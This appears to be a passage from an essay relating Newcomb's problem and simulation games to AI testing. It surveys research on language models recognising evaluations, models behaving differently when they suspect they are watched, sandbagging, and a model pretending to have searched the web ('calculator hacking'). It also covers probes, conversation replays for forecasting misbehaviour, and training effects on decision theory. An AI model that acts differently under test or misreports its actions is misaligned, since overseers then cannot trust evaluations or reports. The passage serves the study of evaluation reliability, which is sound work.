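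Suppose the players are in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. If the simulated players have no device of their own, the device does not help the real players cooperate. Players who have just watched a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will see what they do, so they defect.

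The paper therefore gives the simulated players a device too, so that they first watch a simulation of their own, and so on. Each use of a device has a small chance, such as 1%, of failing to run, which eventually ends the chain. The innermost players choose without seeing anything, the next pair sees what they chose, and this continues outward until the real players choose. All the players, simulated or real, care only about what the real ones receive.

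Suppose everyone cooperates unless they have seen a defection. Let p be the probability that the device runs a simulation when asked. A player who has seen only cooperation has probability 1 − p of being real and p of being simulated. Cooperating leads to a real payoff of 3. Defecting gets 4 if the player is real, but if the player is simulated, everyone further up the chain will see it and defect, and the real payoff will be 1. So defecting is worth

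4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p,

and cooperating is at least as good when p is at least 1/3. At p = 0.99, defecting is worth only 1.03.

The same calculation applies to a repeated prisoner's dilemma that continues after each round with probability p. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last. The paper proves that the two games are equivalent, so results about repeated games also apply to the simulation game. If p is high enough, players can sustain any achievable combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

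Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, one player could demand to exploit the other whenever the number of simulations they have watched is a multiple of ten, and threaten to defect if the other refuses. According to the paper, people are likely to agree to joint simulation only if they expect to gain from it. That may rule out outcomes that leave a player worse off than without joint simulation, but it would not guarantee an equal split.

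A known limit on the number of simulations also prevents cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If there can be at most three simulations, players who have watched three know that they are real, so they defect. Players who have watched two know that any players above them will defect regardless, so they defect as well. The same reasoning applies at each level down to the innermost pair.

Thirders and most halfers agree about the probability of being real, because players know when they choose how many simulations they have watched, and no two pairs in a chain have watched the same number. But players must have no other way to tell whether they are simulated. One objection is that a capable agent could always expose the simulation by running some randomly chosen experiment. The paper takes this objection seriously, but replies that simple programs already go through tests they cannot distinguish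 from real use. It suggests asking which agents are advanced enough to do a particular task but simple enough to simulate convincingly.

The assumption does not have to hold perfectly. Suppose that at p = 0.99, half the time the real players notice proof that they are real, and simulated players never do. The real players defect whenever they notice it, so their average payoff falls from 3 to 2. Players who notice no proof still have good reason to cooperate, because they are probably simulated. But the simulations show only cooperation, so half the time they wrongly predict what the real players will do.

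### Agents that may be in a test

In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) consider someone who tests an AI system that may have conflicting goals and cannot tell tests from real tasks. Tests can catch such a system, and they also give it a reason to behave well on real tasks, since it cannot rule out that any given task is a test. The paper finds that tests can still catch the system if it has partial information about which tasks are tests. That cannot be true for every kind of partial information, since some systems in the model by Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues never misbehave in a test.

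*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the number of tests is random. The tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. An agent that fails a test gets nothing. In the real task, the agent gets 10 for acting badly and 1 for acting well.

If the agent always acts well, it gets 1. If it always acts badly, it averages 2, because one time in five there is no test. Its best policy is to act well with a probability of about 55%, choosing independently each time, which averages 2.43. It then acts badly in the real task about 22% of the time, whereas without tests it would always do so. As in Newcomb's problem with several simulations, CDT also permits a worse policy, in this case always acting badly, because an agent that expects to fail any other test gains too little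 from passing this one.

Tewolde and colleagues also model agents that face several kinds of task, such as a self-driving car tested both in cities and on motorways. An agent may behave well in one kind of task only because it would lose the chance to misbehave in another if it failed a test. Its good behaviour in the first might then depend on how much it could gain by misbehaving in the second.

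## AI systems that are tested, copied or predicted by other systems

Nobody can yet simulate a person's deliberation, but a predictor could easily simulate a program's. Neal points out that if the participant is an AI on an ordinary digital computer, the predictor can copy its complete state, run the copy in the same artificial room on a faster machine, and learn the choice before the original "enters" the room. Physics does not prevent this, because digital computers store their states in a form that anyone with access can duplicate.

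Neal sets aside the case of an AI, because the standard problem is about how humans should decide and the right answer for an AI might be different. He is also unsure whether a program and its exact copy would be two conscious beings or one, and whether the answer matters for anything. If they are two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, also contains two. If they are one, he asks whether a barely perceptible difference in the colours that one copy sees would make them two.

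Causal decision theory favours one-boxing whether the original and its copy are two beings or one being running in two places. If there are two beings, each has an even chance of being the copy, and one-boxing is better by $499,500. If there is one, its choice determines both what is in the opaque box and which boxes the original takes, so one-boxing is better by $999,000.

The zombie reply is also weaker for an AI, as it was for Lewis's atom-for-atom duplicate. An AI and its copy run on the same kind of hardware, so presumably both have experiences or neither does.

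### What keeps a copy from being exact

Even an exact copy of a language model may not repeat the original's choice. These models write a word or part of a word at a time, and usually pick each one at random according to probabilities they calculate, so two copies with the same prompt can diverge after a few words. Someone who controls the random numbers can prevent this, but a tester who doesn't can learn only how likely each choice is.

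The model's surroundings are harder to copy than the model itself. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, such as inspecting files, calling other programs and sending requests over a network, and the results may depend on things outside the conversation. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the tester needs to copy those too. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at OpenAI. Their paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explains that rebuilding every outside system may be infeasible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

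Researchers had a second language model imitate the outside systems. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, showing a judge, also a language model, one real continuation and one simulated one. With a basic imitator, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, though a better judge might still notice a difference.

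### How often models recognise tests

A behavioural test of an AI system is a kind of simulation. The developer watches what the model does in the test and predicts that it will do the same for users. The prediction can fail if the model can tell the test from real use, just as a prediction in Newcomb's problem can fail if the simulated participant notices that the boxes have no weight.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use. They showed each transcript to the model they were studying and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed meant for a real application or for assessment. A transcript's score was the fraction of answers that indicated a test.

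The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest closed model did better than its older ones.

Much of the error seems to come from real conversations that look like tests. In a separate comparison, even the most natural-looking real coding sessions averaged between 0.41 and 0.60, depending on which company's models judged them. The scores also depended on which model had written the transcript, since every judge rated Claude's as more natural. Questions that work well for one model can lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, so small differences between models may reflect the method.

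Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts from OpenAI's own data, and it did much better. It labelled 98.9–100% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

These figures make a "test" label look more reliable than it would be in practice, because real conversations greatly outnumber tests. If there were 1,000 real conversations for every test, the model would wrongly label about 54 real conversations as tests for each test it correctly identified, so fewer than 2% of its "test" labels would be right.

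Models mention tests much less often when they aren't asked about them. Williams and colleagues used two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour such as scheming and cheating. GPT-5.2's written reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% of runs in the first group and 26.8% in the second, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The model reasoned more generally about how someone might be checking its work in 62% and 76% of runs, respectively, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

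A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can look for this with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that a probe could distinguish tests from real use in one of Meta's Llama models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes did so in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

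### What recognition does to behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. Li and colleagues separate the ability to recognise tests from the tendency to act on that recognition, and they call measurement of the tendency "nascent". A model that does act on it might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it treats a simulation as having no real consequences. On tests of ability, it might cheat or deliberately do badly.

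The best evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments that intervene inside the model. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the activations associated with this recognition, and the model's behaviour on safety tests changed. Williams and colleagues have weaker evidence from GPT-5.2's written reasoning. According to an automated monitor, reasoning about being tested was more likely to affect the model's decisions in tests for misaligned behaviour than in replays of real conversations. Such a monitor can be wrong if the written reasoning leaves out what led to the decision.

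Forecasts of misbehaviour based on tests could be far too low if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it thinks are real and in none of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.02% of them. If it also mistakes 5.38% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 1.9% of real conversations, nearly a hundred times the rate in tests. If the tests looked exactly like real conversations, the two rates would be the same, even though the model would still behave differently whenever it suspected a test.

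### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues make tests look real by using conversations that people had with an earlier model. They pick conversations at random, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour, and those rates become the forecast. After release, the researchers use the same graders to check the forecast against real use.

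The researchers tested the method on four releases of ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For some kinds, OpenAI also had traditional tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. For those kinds, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the traditional tests.

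The method predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. In 11 of the 20 categories, the forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, but on average they were no better. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

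To find the cause of the forecast errors, researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay system and the real one, not from changes in what users were asking. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The forecast was bad even though it used an exact copy of the model, because the replay system did not reproduce the model's surroundings well enough.

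The replays largely solved the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 labelled the replays as tests, mentioned being in a test and reasoned about oversight at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Outside auditors cannot easily use this method because they do not have companies' private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method was right only 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often. These forecasts were better than chance, but WildChat contains few of the long sessions with tools that are now common.

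Even perfect replays can miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including a case. Someone who always forecast good behaviour would be right 99.99999% of the time but would miss every catastrophe, just as a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is wrong about every one-boxer. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias. This would not help if the danger came from the new model doing something that nobody had asked the old one to do, and that only the new model can do.

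### How far the comparison with Newcomb's problem goes

A developer who releases a model only if it behaves well in tests is like a predictor who fills the opaque box only if the simulation takes only that box. If the model cannot tell tests from real use and wants the developer to release it, CDT gives it a reason to behave well in both.

A model being tested differs from a participant in Newcomb's problem, who knows the rules and wants the money. The model may lack information about what its developer will do with the results, and it may have no preference about being released. If it behaves well because its goal is to help the user, it does not need to consider predictions. The developer can also retrain a model that misbehaves, so the model that users get may be quite different from the one tested, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem never alters the participant.

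The predictor in Newcomb's problem makes a separate forecast for each participant, while a developer estimates how often a model will misbehave and makes one decision about all its future conversations. In this respect, testing is more like Neal's impersonal problem, where everyone gets the same prediction. Neal called it extravagant to imagine other people's choices changing along with yours, but it is much less extravagant when all of them are copies of the same program.

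Suppose a predictor runs 1,000 test copies of a program and then offers boxes to 1,000,000 real copies. The probability that it fills all the opaque boxes equals the fraction of test copies that took one box. Each copy has about a 0.1% chance of being a test. If it is, taking one box raises the probability that all million boxes are full by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1 billion on average. Given the 0.1% chance of being a test, the expected gain from taking one box is about $1,000,000, while the expected cost of giving up the transparent box is just under $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking one box if the program cares equally about every real copy's winnings.

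This result hardly depends on the number of tests, because with fewer tests a copy is less likely to be in one, but each test has proportionally more influence. The result does depend on whom the program cares about. If a test copy cared about only one of the real copies, its choice would be worth $1,000 to that copy on average. Since the program has only a 0.1% chance of being a test, it would expect to gain $1 from one-boxing and lose about $999, so CDT would recommend taking both boxes. FDT recommends taking one box regardless of whom the program cares about, because the program's output determines what all the copies do.

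### Predicting a model without running it

*Looking Inward* (2024) examined whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers trained models to answer questions about what they would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained other models on records of the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted themselves better than the others predicted them, which suggests that they used something besides those records.

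The researchers propose that the model internally simulates its own answer and then works out the property it was asked about. If so, self-prediction still relies on simulation. The advantage in self-prediction appeared only on simple tasks and disappeared when the answer was long. The researchers acknowledge that, for practical purposes, "one could simply run the model on that situation". This is usually true for a developer, but not for a rival company that cannot get a copy of the model.

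Such a rival could try statistical prediction. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* describes a method that observes a model in five to ten strategic situations and forecasts the model's behaviour in others. The forecasts accounted for 51% of the variation in behaviour on average, and up to 70%, which could be enough for a category predictor.

*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post, suggests training a predictor on a model's weights and activations. Existing probes are more limited, but they can detect whether a model recognises a test and give clues about what it is doing. Anthropic found signs in Mythos 5's activations that it was aware that certain reckless actions were transgressive, but these signs appeared while it was taking the actions, which is too late for a forecast. Reading activations also requires running the model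 at least part of the way, so a predictor using a probe can skip only the rest of the computation.

### How language models choose

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems for language models, now called DTBench. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists 537 questions in it. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Guessing would score 40% on the first kind, and *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 98%. A leading model's choice of one box is therefore unlikely to result from misunderstanding the problem.

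The 2024 work also found that more capable models tended to favour EDT over CDT. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that Anthropic found the same pattern when it tested Claude Opus 4.7. But some of the attitude questions are hard to interpret. In one, described in a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1: The Model Card*, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will learn to behave as CDT recommends, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who accepts EDT could also think that no warning was necessary.

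In informal surveys, language models have broadly agreed on Newcomb's problem itself. *Every Major LLM Is a 1 Box Smoking Thirder* reports answers from seven leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box, accepted the thirder position in the Sleeping Beauty problem and, as the title indicates, would smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

Several theories support both one-boxing and smoking. FDT recommends both, as does EDT with the tickle defence. A CDT agent that accepts thirding and thinks it might be a simulation would also do both. The models may also be repeating text from their training data. A reader of a forum copy of the first survey noticed that some models' answers used the name "Omega" for the predictor, which is the usual name on LessWrong but not among philosophers.

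Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models act when their choices might be linked. They put each model in a prisoner's dilemma, told it how similar the other player was on a scale from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten decisions at each level. When the researchers did not mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. When they did mention it, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

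Whether such a switch makes sense depends on what the percentage means. If similarity is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, EDT recommends cooperating above two thirds, given the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemmas (3 or 0 for cooperating, 4 or 1 for defecting). But the models most often assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect, which lowers the threshold to one third.

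The other models were less consistent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to treat the other player as an independent decision-maker, as a follower of CDT would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, which no standard decision theory would recommend. Some models also cooperated when the researchers told them a similarity score existed but was unavailable, or gave them a score that was random noise. These models were responding partly to the mention of similarity rather than to evidence about what the other player would do.

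The models' written reasoning usually gave maximising their own payoff as the goal and rarely mentioned the two players' combined payoff, which suggests that they were not cooperating out of kindness. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy of themselves, so shared identity does not seem to be the reason either.

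Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers collected 16 responses to each prompt, scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

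This procedure favours defection even though the copies think alike. If 8 of the 16 responses cooperate, each cooperator averages −0.07 and each defector 1.07, so training reinforces defection until every copy defects and gets 0, although each would have got 1 if all had cooperated. The scoring compares responses within a group, where one response can change while the others stay fixed, and CDT evaluates a choice in the same way.

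The effect spread to abstract questions. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT was the correct theory. On DTBench, 24 of its answers changed from EDT to CDT and 2 changed the other way. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100. The researchers had designed the training to produce the effect with as few resources as possible, and they expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and noisier in more general multi-agent training. They think a developer might easily override it by training for a different attitude.
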